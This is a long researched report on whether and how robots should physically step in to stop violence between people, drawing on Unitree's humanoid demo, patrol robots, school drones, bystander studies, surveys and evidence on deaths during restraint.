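# When a robot should physically intervene to prevent harm between people

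## What does it mean for a robot to step in between people?

On October 21, 2026, the Chinese company Unitree Robotics released a one-minute video of its new humanoid robot, the H2-X. The robot kicks, flips and jumps from a four-metre platform, and in other scenes it protects people. It confronts a man with a knife, pulls a pedestrian away from an oncoming car and lifts the front of another car off a trapped dummy. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026) described the scenes as possible uses in security and rescue, and quoted social media users who hoped to have such a robot guard their home one day.

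Until recently, the question of what a robot should do about violence between people came up mostly in fiction. Factory robots work behind fences or at fixed stations, and the robots that move among the public mostly clean, carry or patrol. But a robot with two arms and the weight of an adult can physically get between people. If it works in a care home, a shop or a school, sooner or later one person will attack another in front of it. Someone must decide beforehand whether it should stand still, call for help or put its body in the way.

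The video is weak evidence that any robot can do this well. Reporters disagree on what the H2-X did to the man with the knife. Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) describes the robot disarming him. Landymore (2026) writes in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* that it scared him off, and the Korean reporter 김 (2026) writes in *유니트리 H2-X 공개…'경호·차량 들어올리기' 시연, 최대 8시간 작동* that it blocked his way. A robot can block a man's path without touching him, but to take a knife from him it has to seize or strike his arm.

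Unitree also has not disclosed what controlled the robot. Landymore points out that it may have acted on its own, followed a teleoperator (a person steering it from a distance) or replayed programmed moves. If it replayed programmed moves, the video shows a stunt and is no evidence that the robot can recognise an attack.

Unitree published no figures for force either. It built the H2-X on its existing H2 model, which is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 70 kg, but it has not confirmed that the new robot keeps those specifications. *China's Unitree 1.8m humanoid robot knocks out rival bot in boxing bout* (Ngo, 2025) describes a sparring video in which a single knee strike from the H2 lifted a 35 kg robot off the ground. In a more worrying scene, from the H2-X video, the robot dives to save a child dummy from a slowly moving car and sends the dummy flying onto the pavement. Landymore thinks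 a real child would have suffered brain damage. The car might have done less harm than the rescue.

A one-minute edit doesn't show how many attempts each scene took, so viewers can't judge the robot's reliability from it. The knife attack was staged, and the car rescues used props. The advertised eight hours of endurance is for standing. Unitree advises onlookers to stay two to three metres away from the robot, according to Free Press Journal. That advice is hard to reconcile with working as a bodyguard, which requires the robot to be within arm's reach of the person it protects.

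### Six levels of intervention

*Embodied AI* is an AI system that controls a physical body, such as a humanoid, a wheeled robot or a drone. The robot in Unitree's video was an example only if an AI system was controlling it. A remotely controlled robot may look the same, but its pilot makes the judgments, so the robot is closer to a tool.

What a robot does about violence comes in degrees. Suppose that a man in a corridor shoves another man, who staggers back against the wall. A robot with two arms is a few steps away. It has six options, in rising order of how far it goes:

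- Watch: the robot keeps its cameras on the two men and records what happens.
- Alert: it sends a message to a guard, a nurse or the police.
- Speak: it tells the first man to stop, or tells both men that help is coming.
- Block: it puts its body or an arm in the first man's path without gripping him. To shove again, he has to go around the robot or through it.
- Hold: it grips or pins him so that he cannot move freely.
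- Separate: it moves the two men apart by pushing, pulling or carrying one of them.

The large increase in risk comes when the robot goes from speaking to blocking. If it mistakes two friends fooling about for a fight, an alert sends a guard on a wasted walk and a spoken warning causes some embarrassment. If it moves between them, its weight could injure anyone in the corridor.

The levels are ordered by how much control the robot takes over people's bodies, which is only loosely related to how badly it may hurt them. A 70 kg machine that lunges into a gap to block could knock down a frail man who would have stayed standing if it had slowly gripped his elbow instead. A robot can also combine levels. One that blocks should presumably have sent an alert already, since it cannot stand between two angry men indefinitely.

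Striking is not on the list, and neither is the use of a weapon. A robot can in principle block, hold or separate people without injuring anyone, whereas a strike usually works by hurting the person it lands on. This leaves out a good deal of what the H2-X does in its video, which is full of knees, elbows and spinning kicks. (Unitree has signed an industry pledge against weaponised robots, though a knee is not obviously a weapon.)

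### Harm between people, and "robot self-defense"

Unitree's video combines situations that call for different reasoning. Lifting a car off someone is a response to an accident. The robot may do it badly, as the child dummy shows, but nobody in the scene wants the person to stay trapped, and the robot does not have to overpower one person to help another. To stop the second shove in the corridor, the robot does have to overpower a man who has not agreed to it, based on a judgement about who is attacking whom.

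Self-harm is different because the robot would be restraining the same person it is trying to protect. If the man in the corridor is beating his own head against the wall, the hard questions are about his consent and his state of mind. If he kicks the robot, the damage is to property. The robot might reasonably back away, but fighting back would put a person at risk to avoid the cost of repairs.

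Researchers call the remaining case, in which a robot uses force on one person to protect another, "robot self-defense". *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a robot using force to defend someone "in the robot's care" when an attacker poses an immediate physical danger and there is no safe way to retreat. The name is a little misleading, since the robot is not the one under attack. Cooney and colleagues exclude robots that defend only themselves, because robots can be repaired or replaced.

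In the corridor, force by the robot falls outside the definition if the shoved man can walk away, because safe retreat is possible, or if the first man has finished and is leaving, because there is no immediate threat. The phrase "in the robot's care" is harder to apply. It fits a robot that accompanies one person, such as a bodyguard or a personal assistant. But in a care home both men may be residents, and then the man the robot would have to restrain is also in its care.

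Cooney and colleagues list milder things a robot could do before resorting to force: message the police or security staff, announce the attack aloud, sound a siren, flash lights, document the crime, or try to calm, distract, negotiate with or obstruct the attacker. These range roughly from watching to blocking. The authors mainly consider a scenario where these measures fail because attacker and victim are already pressed together, the attack is fast and deadly, and the victim can neither stop it nor get away. With no gap to step into, the robot would have to hold or separate people to help, and those are the levels of intervention where a mistake does the most harm.

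Their other main point concerns which robots the question applies to. Earlier work looked at machines built for security. Cooney and colleagues are interested in robots whose main job is something else, such as a vehicle, a cleaning robot or a humanoid in health care, and which might carry a general responsibility to help, much as people do. A cleaning robot may be the only thing moving in a building late at night, when few people are around to intervene. They even consider a smart home that opens its door to a victim and raises barriers against the attacker. When they reviewed the literature they kept 107 publications, and none directly addressed self-defense as a secondary function of a social robot. (They also surveyed people in Japan and the United States, who broadly accepted the idea.)

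This matters for design as well as ethics. The builder of a security robot can choose its weight, sensors and grip with a violent person in mind. If a care robot is to break up a fight, it has to do so with a body designed for lifting trays or helping someone out of a chair.

### What exists now

Most robots that do security work stay at the bottom of the scale. Cooney and colleagues describe several as of 2023. The Cobalt robot patrols office buildings and alerts a human when it finds an open window or a person in a restricted area. A robot from the American company Knightscope scans licence plates and detects nearby mobile phones. In Tokyo, Mira Robotics tested a patrol robot called Ugo in an office building, and gave it a cute appearance so that it would not intimidate people. The software in such robots flags anomalies, and a person decides how to respond. If one of them passed the two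 men in the corridor, the most we could expect is a message to the guard's desk. However, some security robots made by the Japanese company Secom can emit smoke, which does not fit neatly into any of the six levels.

Police robots are often stronger, but officers steer them. According to Cooney and colleagues, US police typically use them for bomb disposal and scouting, and most SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs and similar emergencies) have access to one. These robots can watch a scene, and a negotiator can speak through one that has a loudspeaker. Some departments limit what their machines may carry. For example, *Uses and Parameters*, the DC Metropolitan Police Department's drone policy, prohibits arming drones, even with less-lethal weapons. One research prototype, the Go-Between, comes close to literally stepping between people. Reuben Brewer of the research institute SRI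 International built it to extend on a rod from a police car to the window of a stopped car, so that officer and driver can talk by video without the officer walking up. It also has a spike strip to stop the driver from driving away, but it can't block a person on foot.

The machines that go furthest against an attacker are drones for American schools. They come from a company in Austin, Texas, led by Justin Marston, which the press calls both Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense. The drones sit in boxes in school hallways. When a teacher presses an alert button, pilots in an Austin control room fly them towards the attacker using on-board cameras and maps of the building (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*). The company aims for the drones to arrive within 15 seconds.

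Marston told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the drone sounds a siren and the operators order the person to drop the gun, lie down and surrender, then use pepper spray if that fails. The drones can also ram a person at 60 miles per hour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). In a demonstration reported in The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (2026), one hit a punching dummy hard enough to knock it down.

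The drones go straight from speaking to causing pain. The Washington Times (2025) gives their weight as four to six pounds. An aircraft that light cannot hold anyone or pull two people apart, and it would not block a determined adult for long. The company has set its threshold accordingly, and the shove in the corridor falls well below it. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could act if one of the students pulled a knife.

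People make the decisions throughout. A teacher raises the alarm, a company commander in Texas decides whether to engage, and certified pilots do the flying, according to Facilities Dive. They could still hit the wrong person. Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school security consultancy, worries that a pilot making a split-second decision could mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the shooter, especially after a teacher's false alarm.

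Deltona High School in Florida, with about 1,700 students, was the first to install the drone system, at the end of the 2025-26 school year. By July 2026 at least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to have it. At that point the company had tested the drones only in simulations. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) described remote pilots as able to deploy them at Deltona. Florida plans to evaluate its trial by counting violent incidents, measuring response times and asking people whether they feel safer. These measures would not show how often a pilot is likely to pick the wrong target.

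The remaining category is general-purpose humanoids, for which Cooney and colleagues' question matters most. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) describes an industry moving quickly from laboratory demonstrations to real-world use. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October 2026 that the company had produced roughly 10,000 to 20,000 units of its smaller G1 humanoid since May 2024. Security is not the main purpose of most such robots. Unitree designed the H2 as a "safe and friendly service robot" that would eventually live in people's homes, according to eHangzhou's *Would you like to live with this humanoid robot in the future?* (2026). A year after launching it, the company was presenting the same platform as a bodyguard.

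A humanoid of that size is physically equipped for all six levels. It can already block a corridor by standing in it, and with arms and enough grip it could try to hold or separate people. It is much less clear who would decide to intervene than with the drones, where the decision belongs to an identifiable commander in a room in Austin. An owner or a remote operator could steer the robot, or its own software could act on what its cameras pick up. Landymore asked whether the H2-X would recognize when to intervene without being told, but Unitree has not said.

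## What is lost when a robot stands by, and do people want it to act?

In 2019 a fight broke out in the parking lot of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, California, where the police had a robot on patrol. The Knightscope machine was about five feet tall, weighed almost 400 pounds and had the word "POLICE" on its body. Cogo Guebara, who was in the park with her children, ran over and pushed its emergency button. A voice from the robot told her to step out of the way. She kept pushing the button and crouched in front of the camera in case it needed to see her face. NBC News reported in *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) that the button did not yet connect to the police department and that the calls went to Knightscope instead.

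Rudy Espericuta, who was with Guebara, dialled 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, a woman left on a stretcher, bleeding from a cut on her head. The robot had continued along its route, humming and asking visitors to keep the park clean.

The robot failed at alerting, the second-lowest level of intervention. It has no arms, and nobody expected it to pull the fighters apart. It only had to pass on a call, which someone then made by phone. The case is a good argument for connecting the button but a poor one for giving robots the power to use force.

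It also shows how a robot can be worse than no robot. Without the robot, Guebara would presumably have phoned the police straight away. Instead she spent the first moments of the emergency seeking help from a machine that seemed able to provide it. Nobody knows how long this delayed her call or whether a faster call would have prevented the woman's injury, so the delay may have done no harm. But other people in the park relied on the robot too. A concession worker told NBC News that parents felt they could leave their children there, and that he felt more comfortable walking to his car after a late shift. One visitor wondered whether she should still call 911 in an emergency. The park had no sign explaining this, because the police chief, Cosme Lozano, did not want to advertise features that did not work yet.

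Knightscope had its own reason to leave people guessing. Stacey Stephens, an executive vice president, confirmed that the public's uncertainty about what the robot can do is part of how it deters crime. A thief who overrates the robot may go somewhere else, but a bystander who overrates it runs to a dead button. It is hard to see how the company could keep the first effect and lose the second. (Lozano said crime in the patrol zone had gone down. He admitted that this is hard to measure, and his evidence was that the police had rarely needed the robot's footage.)

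Cooney and colleagues have the same worry about robots that could defend someone. They suggest that bystanders may feel no need to help if a large robot is nearby, regardless of its actual ability, and that people may be slower to flee. These are conjectures, but they also cite an experiment by Connolly and colleagues that points the same way, in which people witnessed the abuse of a robot while other robots were present. People were more likely to try to help when the other robots appeared sad than when those robots ignored the abuse. If this carries over to human victims, a robot that ignores a fight may discourage the people around it from stepping in. How much help would be lost depends on how much people help each other in the first place.

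### How often people step in

A victim needs at least one person to help, and it doesn't matter which. The experiments behind the "bystander effect" instead measured how likely each individual was to help. After the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours were said to have watched without acting, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané ran experiments on why witnesses stay passive. They found that a person is less likely to help when others are present. This finding is in most psychology textbooks, and for decades the usual answer was that little is lost when a robot stands by. But many of the experiments behind it used trivial emergencies, such as someone dropping pencils or coins.

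Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, used surveillance footage of 219 conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster to measure how often bystanders intervene. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and on average almost four did. The rate did not differ significantly between the cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe. The researchers counted bystanders as intervening if they made calming gestures or touches, blocked contact between the parties, held, pushed or pulled an aggressor away, consoled a victim or gave practical help to someone injured.

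That is a generous definition, and the conflicts ranged from animated disagreements to serious violence. Earlier estimates were lower. One study of case files from reported assaults found mediation by a bystander in 10.8% of incidents, and another found intervention in 73.8%. Observers in bars saw someone try to calm things down in roughly 26% to 40% of assaults. Philpot and colleagues argue that files and live observers miss a lot in a chaotic scene, which seems right. Their own footage had no sound, so they could not count people who only shouted "calm down". The true figure for street fights is probably high, even if many of the interventions counted in "nine out of ten" were only open-hand gestures.

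The more important result for robots is that each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by a factor of about 1.1, with 16 bystanders present on average. On a busy street at night, then, a victim may lose little if a robot stands by, because someone else will probably step in. Victims would lose the most where few other people are around, as with a cleaning robot in an empty building or a care robot on a night ward. The cameras covered shopping and nightlife districts, so the 90.9% figure is very weak evidence about those places.

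### Does it stop the fight?

Researchers who study this kind of footage tend to think that stepping in works. In *The Helpful Bystander* (Discover Society, 2019), a group that had worked with hundreds of recordings wrote that their impression was that persistent efforts to calm a conflict help, with only a few exceptions. They added that the evidence now suggests intervention is helpful from the victim's perspective.

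Ejbye-Ernst (2023), in *Does Third-Party Intervention Matter?*, followed conflicts over time in footage from Amsterdam and found that intervention led the antagonists to stop. Physically forceful intervention had this effect, but expressions of disapproval did not. Lindegaard (2025), in *Bystanders form a resource for public safety*, concludes from the same line of research that physical intervention de-escalates assaults and that milder forms, such as distraction, work less well.

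This is the best evidence that a robot limited to watching, alerting and speaking would fail to stop some preventable harm, but it falls well short of showing that a robot should use force. Bystanders choose when to step in, and they may do so when a fight is already dying down. Following events in order reduces that problem but cannot remove it. If the Amsterdam footage was silent, as Philpot and colleagues' was, the study also could not test the effect of a loud, clear order, which a robot would give. The people in the footage were also adjusting their grip and position by the second.

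One conflict in Ejbye-Ernst's thesis, *Intervention in (inter)action* (2022), shows how much bystanders adjust their actions as a conflict changes. A man arrives at an Amsterdam grocery store just after closing time and a security guard turns him away. They argue, walk apart and come back several times. One onlooker decides it is over and rides off on his scooter. Then the customer punches the guard and both men fall over wrestling. Two passers-by drag the customer away while the guard's colleague tries to hold the guard back. The guard gets free and kicks the customer, who is still on the ground. Soon eight other people surround the two men, most of them standing between the two. Even so, the customer breaks loose and the two men head for each other again. A bystander who had only been holding up his palms now grabs the guard's shirt and pulls him backwards with his full weight.

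A lone robot would have struggled here. Holding the customer, who threw the first punch, would have pinned him in place for the kick, and a robot that left after the first separation would have been gone when the fight resumed. In the footage, several people intervened with both men at once, which seems to be typical of what succeeds. According to the review *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, Levine and colleagues found that de-escalation depends on larger groups and on bystanders coordinating with each other. Lindegaard describes a common sequence in which people first object, then separate the parties, and then calm them down. A robot could perhaps do one of these jobs while people do the others.

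Human helpers are not neutral. Researchers at the NSCR, the Dutch institute for the study of crime and law enforcement, found that people tend to restrain their own friend rather than the stranger. When a man and a woman have been equally aggressive, helpers are more likely to try to stop the man. Lindegaard reports that people who know someone in the conflict are up to twenty times more likely to take an active role. A robot might be fairer because it has no personal ties to the people fighting. But a friend's "come on, leave it" may work because it comes from a friend, and a robot lacks that standing.

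### How dangerous is it for people to help?

Cooney and colleagues argue for sending in a machine because a human helper could get hurt, and a machine is replaceable and would not feel fear. The strength of this argument depends on how often helpers get hurt.

Bystanders who intervene in ordinary public conflicts are rarely attacked. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners*, tracked bystanders in 93 recordings from three cities. Of the 337 who only tried to calm the conflict, 12 (3.6%) became victims of physical aggression. Half of those were hit once, and most of the others were shoved a few times. None faced a weapon or was attacked while on the ground. Of the 602 bystanders who stayed out of the conflict, one became a victim. Stepping in when the conflict was already violent did not measurably raise the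 risk, although with so few victims the study could easily have missed an effect.

The risk is higher in some types of incident. In footage of Copenhagen assaults serious enough for a police report, just over one in ten of the interveners who only tried to calm people down were attacked. In a study of sexual assaults that Liebst and colleagues cite, 17.8% of interveners were hurt or threatened. In the average street quarrel, therefore, using a robot would spare human interveners a small risk of being punched but would bring a heavy machine into a crowd.

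A robot that gets in the way of an armed robber could turn a theft into a shooting. A robbery typically ends once the robber has what he wants, whereas an assault may continue until someone stops it. Lindegaard finds that bystanders intervene much less often in commercial robberies, where the danger may be life-threatening, and that confronting the robber puts them at serious risk. That danger makes a replaceable robot seem more useful in a robbery than in an assault, but her advice for robberies is to look after the victim and call professionals.

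### A robot against a gunman in virtual reality

All of this evidence concerns people. The main direct evidence on what a robot might add comes from an experiment on a much more extreme kind of violence. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg and Wagner, 2025), 150 university participants played a school gunman. All were men, since nearly all school shooters are, and their average age was 23.5. They wore a headset and used attachments on their shoes to walk through a replica of Columbine High School in Colorado, the site of a notorious school shooting. After a practice session and a tour of the building, they had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and staff as possible.

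Two wheeled robots, one on each floor, tried to interfere. McClurg and Wagner imagine that a school would already have these robots for another purpose, such as cleaning, and that an alarm would switch them to emergency duty. The researchers varied how the robots approached the gunman and how they distracted him. In the "passive" approach, the robot followed him at a distance of five metres. In the "aggressive" approach, software predicted where he would be in five seconds and the robot raced there. The robot then distracted him by its presence alone, with a siren and flashing lights, or with both plus puffs of smoke.

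| Condition | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 35.23 | |
| Aggressive, presence alone | 32.10 | −9% |
| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.23 | −17% |
| Passive, siren, lights and smoke | 24.80 | −30% |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.83 | −46.6% |

The main result, in the last row, is that an aggressive robot with every distraction cut the number of victims by 46.6%. This difference remains significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.001). The average across all robot conditions was 26.24 victims, about a quarter fewer than with no robot, but that difference is no longer significant after the correction (p = 0.057).

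Most of the benefit appears to come from the smoke. Adding smoke to the aggressive robot with siren and lights lowered the number of victims by about 10, a statistically significant change. Switching from the passive to the aggressive approach, with smoke in both cases, lowered it by 6, which was not significant even before correction. The robot that only drove into the gunman's path, which is close to pure blocking, had little effect, plausibly because a gunman can shoot past a robot. Blocking might still work against an unarmed attacker.

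McClurg and Wagner think the smoke overloaded participants' perception and forced them to briefly shift attention away from victims. A simpler explanation may be that the smoke hid the victims. Participants spent about 10% of the time looking at the aggressive robot both when it used no other distractions and when it combined siren, lights and smoke, yet they shot far fewer people in the second case. Smoke also hides the robot, however, so gaze is an imperfect measure of distraction. If visibility is what matters, a smoke machine on the ceiling might achieve much of the same reduction in shootings without anyone having to trust a robot's judgement about where to drive.

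The numbers also depend on favourable assumptions. The robots always knew where the gunman was, because the experiment assumed that surveillance cameras would track him and that someone had raised the alarm. They had no sensor errors or delays and could move at 130% of the participant's walking speed. The simulated students hid or fled according to fixed probabilities. McClurg and Wagner acknowledge that real smoke might slow people trying to escape. A real attacker might learn to ignore the robot, or destroy it.

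The participants were acting. McClurg and Wagner reply that in their earlier work, role-players matched real school shooters on shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. This helps show how people shoot, but is much less useful for predicting how a real gunman would react to a robot, since a volunteer in a headset has no reason to fear the robot.

McClurg and Wagner dropped two of the six robot conditions in a full design, the passive robot with presence alone and the passive robot with siren and lights, because participants in pilot studies rarely noticed the passive robot. That made the study affordable, but it left untested a robot that only keeps its distance and makes noise, which many operators would probably choose first. The paper also describes the control group inconsistently. In one passage, the "no robot" condition comes from a previous study, while in others it is a group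 of 30 included in this one, with random assignment to conditions. The totals fit the second account, since four robot groups of 30 plus a control group of 30 make 150. If the first is right, the researchers did not randomly assign participants to robot or no robot, and differences in recruitment or pay could explain part of the 46.6%. The effect of the smoke would hold either way, because it is based on comparisons between the robot groups.

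### Do people obey robots?

Smoke is an unusual tool for a robot. Most robots that see an attack will be able to speak long before they have any other way to intervene, so it matters whether people do what a robot tells them.

Experiments on whether people obey robots, reviewed by McClurg and Wagner, have had inconsistent results. Cormier and colleagues had either a robot or a person supervise participants doing a tedious computer task, and participants protested significantly more to the robot. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot and might not accept its authority to punish. Agrawal and Williams found that people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they perceived it as more human-like, but several other experiments found no significant effect of human-like design.

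Findings also conflict on whether people comply more with a robot that has authority. In one experiment, participants were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, while in another they complied more with a robot that had no authority. In a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues, participants worked in a team with a person and a robot, and whichever of the two had authority influenced them more. This suggests that a robot's orders may have more influence when people know that someone has put it in charge. A patrol robot has less authority to begin with if visitors call it "Wall-E", as some did in Salt Lake Park.

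A robot's wording may also matter. Experiments have found that people comply more with coercive language than with offers of reward, and more when the tone matches the seriousness of the task. This gives designers some reason to have a robot say "Stop, the police are coming" rather than "Please be kind to each other".

Still, a bored participant in a laboratory is very different from a man who is hitting someone. The Amsterdam footage is a more realistic guide, and there expressions of disapproval did little even when they came from people. Cooney and colleagues also warn that a feeble intervention could make things worse, because an attacker who discovers that the robot can't do anything may feel encouraged. A robot that speaks up should therefore have some way to back up its words, even if it is only a guard who is actually coming.

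### What people say they would accept

Cooney and colleagues tested public opinion with eight short animations. In each one, an attacker attacks a victim and a defender comes to help. Viewers rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions on a scale from 1 to 7. After removing invalid answers, the researchers had 299 responses from Japan and 249 from the United States.

Five animations varied the defender and the attacker, with pushing as the only force. When the attacker was human, Japanese viewers found a human defender most acceptable, followed by a humanoid robot and then an autonomous vehicle. Americans also put the vehicle last but did not distinguish significantly between the human and the humanoid. Only the Japanese average for the vehicle fell below neutral. Japanese viewers found it more acceptable to push a robot attacker than a human one.

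The other three animations showed a humanoid facing a human attacker who used lethal force. Japanese viewers most preferred the robot to disarm the attacker, then to push him, and ranked lethal force well below both. Americans also rated lethal force lowest but showed no clear preference between disarming and pushing. They accepted lethal force by the robot more readily than Japanese viewers, who rated the two gentler responses higher than Americans did. Cooney and colleagues call the gentlest response both "disarming" and "blocking".

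People are less enthusiastic about intervention by robots they might meet in the street. Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked about delivery robots that encounter violence, in two online questionnaires with 80 and 100 participants. They varied whether the violence was verbal or physical, whether a civilian or a police officer committed it, and whether the robot was wheeled or humanoid. Participants agreed more with intervention by a human than by a robot, even though they often thought the robot would be more effective. The samples were small, but the result is important because it means that proving a robot works would not be enough to make people want it. They may object to a machine using force on people at all, or they may doubt that a delivery company should decide when to intervene.

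Participants preferred certain responses, such as filming. Filming is easy, involves no physical contact and may produce evidence, but it does nothing to separate two people, so it is close to the bottom of the scale. The street footage supports the physical options near the top, so a robot cannot follow both the footage and the participants' preference.

Seassau and colleagues treat violence by the police as a special case. The usual advice to call the police makes little sense when an officer is using force. The officer may also be making a lawful arrest, which a robot would obstruct by intervening. Filming might be the only response that is useful whoever turns out to be in the right. The researchers also want designers to involve communities that are often victims of violence, since an average over all respondents can hide the views of the people most likely to encounter the robot during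 a violent incident.

None of these answers gives a robot permission to restrain anyone. The person it would hold has not consented, and a rating of 5 out of 7 from an online panel does not change that. People also rated a robot that made no mistakes. The animations showed who was attacking whom, and the defender stopped the attacker, so the ratings don't show how people would judge a robot that injured an innocent person by mistake. Cooney and colleagues recruited their American sample through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. About two-thirds of the sample were men, who the researchers note tend to be more in favour of using force.

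The survey also cannot show whether people would blame a robot for doing nothing, because every animation showed a defender taking action. Someone might find it acceptable for a robot to push an attacker and still not blame the robot, or its owner, if it had only called for help. The ratings alone therefore do not establish that a robot must act. Whether even a human bystander has a legal duty to rescue is a separate question.

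People with little direct experience of a robot may also base their opinions on a mistaken idea of what it can do. Most of the people NBC News spoke to in Salt Lake Park liked the patrol robot, and all of them admitted they didn't know everything it could do.

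## What harm can a robot do by stepping in?

On July 7, 2016, a 300-pound Knightscope patrol robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, said that the robot hit his head, that he fell on his face and that the robot kept moving. Farber (2016) reported in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* that it ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break. A guard reportedly told the parents that the same robot had hurt another child days earlier.

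Knightscope gave a different account in a statement printed in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016). It said that the robot veered left to avoid the boy, he ran backwards into it, and it stopped. The company added that the robot's sensors "registered no vibration alert" and that its motors did not fault as they would on meeting an obstacle, presumably as evidence that it had not driven over him. But even on the company's account, the boy hit the robot hard enough to fall, and a machine with nearly 30 sensors did not register the impact.

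This robot was only patrolling, and such robots typically travel at about one mile per hour. A robot that breaks up a fight has to move faster and touch people on purpose. It may misjudge the scene and use force on someone who was doing no harm, or it may judge correctly and still injure someone with the force it uses. Better perception would help with misjudgements, but the record of human restraint shows that even a correctly chosen hold can kill.

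### Deaths under restraint

In June 2024, hotel staff in Milwaukee pinned D'Vontaye Mitchell face down outside a Hyatt. He had been combative in the lobby, according to a medical examiner's report quoted in ABC News' *Death of a Black man pinned down by security guards*. The staff held him for eight to nine minutes, according to Associated Press' *Ex-hotel workers sentenced in Mitchell death* (2025), and he stopped responding while they waited for the police. One worker told investigators that he had at one point told a colleague to ease off, which the colleague did, and that none of them thought Mitchell had stopped breathing (FOX6 News' *D'Vontaye Mitchell death*). Mitchell was obese, had heart disease and had taken cocaine and methamphetamine. The medical examiner found "restraint asphyxia" and ruled the death a homicide, so the way the staff held him was fatal even if they were right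 to remove him from the hotel.

Sudden deaths during restraint are rare, but they have much in common. Tyr, Lindeman and colleagues (2025), in *Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden*, found 52 between 1992 and 2024, or 0.17 per million inhabitants a year. In 47 of them the person was face down. Police alone restrained the person in about 60% of cases, and the rest involved security guards, prison guards, nursing staff or civilians. Someone had applied pressure or a manual hold in 34 cases, most often to the back. However, two people died while nursing staff restrained them face down, and no cuffs or pressure were recorded in either case, so a rule against leaning on people would not prevent every death.

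Tyr and colleagues propose that these deaths happen in two phases. First, during a desperate struggle, the muscles release large amounts of acid and carbon dioxide into the blood. To clear it, the person must breathe 80 to 100 litres of air a minute, compared with 4 to 6 at rest. Then, if someone pins him so that his chest cannot fully expand, the acid builds up until his heart stops. Blood samples from fifteen of the Swedish cases had an average pH of 6.52, compared with a normal range of 7.35 to 7.45. That is far more acidic than the blood of most people whose hearts stop for other reasons.

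The researchers do not claim to have proved this sequence. They also think it occurs almost exclusively in people who are delirious and severely agitated, so a sober man in an ordinary scuffle is probably at much lower risk. But the risk still matters for a robot on a psychiatric ward or in a care home, where it would meet delirious people regularly.

Some doctors dispute that a restrained person's position matters. According to a review by Kersting, Hirsch and Steinert, *Physical Harm and Death in the Context of Coercive Measures* (2019), a Canadian study of 3,564 police cases found no ill effects from face-down restraint and one death in a person lying face up. In laboratory studies, healthy volunteers have lain face down after moderate exercise without serious consequences. But researchers cannot ethically push volunteers to the brink of collapse and then pin them. In *Studying asphyxiation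 in the lab*, Fischer and Jukola (2026) argue that it is much easier for experiments to show that a position can kill than that it cannot, because a finding of safety covers only the conditions tested. The same limit would apply to a manufacturer that tested its robot's hold on fit, calm employees.

Journalists made the largest American count of deaths after police used force that is not supposed to kill, including holds, blows and Tasers. They identified at least 1,036 deaths between 2012 and 2021. *Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force* (Dunklin, 2024) reports that in about 30% of cases officers were stopping someone who was injuring others or posed a danger, which is the same justification a protective robot would have. In roughly 25%, the person threatened no one or had at most committed a minor infraction, so the force looks like a mistake from the start. The count does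 not show that force caused every death, since some people died of overdoses and medical officials blamed the police at least partly in only about half of the cases.

Official records are worse, since federal mortality data flagged police involvement in at most 34% of the deaths that the journalists found. In Maryland, independent pathologists re-examined 87 deaths during or after restraint. All three reviewers concluded that the death should have been ruled a homicide in 36 cases, and two of the three did in five more (Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Findings of Independent Audit* (2025)). The medical examiner's office had called these deaths undetermined, accidental or natural. "Homicide" here means that another person's deliberate act contributed to the death, whether or not that act was a crime. By July 2026 the medical examiner's office had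 not changed any of the 41 rulings, according to Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families* (2026). Any estimate of how dangerous a given hold is has to start from figures like these.

### Injury and fear in care

Non-fatal injuries are much more common. Kersting and colleagues found that physical restraint injured psychiatric patients in 0.8% to 4% of cases. In the largest dataset, from British mental health trusts between 2013 and 2017, the injury rate was about 1% for patients and 3% for staff. In one British clinic, the rates were 4% and 17%. The staff injuries are an argument for using a robot, which could take the kicks and bites in their place.

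In 2023, a single English mental health trust recorded 762 face-down restraints, and 31 patients injured in physical restraint of any kind (Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *FOI 0305 2024* (2025)). These figures come from the trust's incident reporting system, so they exclude unreported injuries.

Longer restraint seems to be more dangerous. Baandrup and Kruse (2024), in *Investigating the association of mechanical restraint with somatic harmful outcomes*, followed 13,022 Danish psychiatric patients whom staff had strapped to a bed with a belt. In the 30 days after restraint, the patients' risk of death was about 5.5 times as high as in other periods of their lives, and their risk of injury was 2.3 times as high. This amounts to one extra death per 4,043 restraints. Each additional day in the belt was associated with more cardiac arrests, injuries and deaths. Staff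 use belts when patients are most ill, which could explain part of these increases, and a comparison with patients who had experienced other kinds of coercion found no significant difference in deaths. Still, the result matters for robots because a mechanical arm can keep holding someone for as long as it has power.

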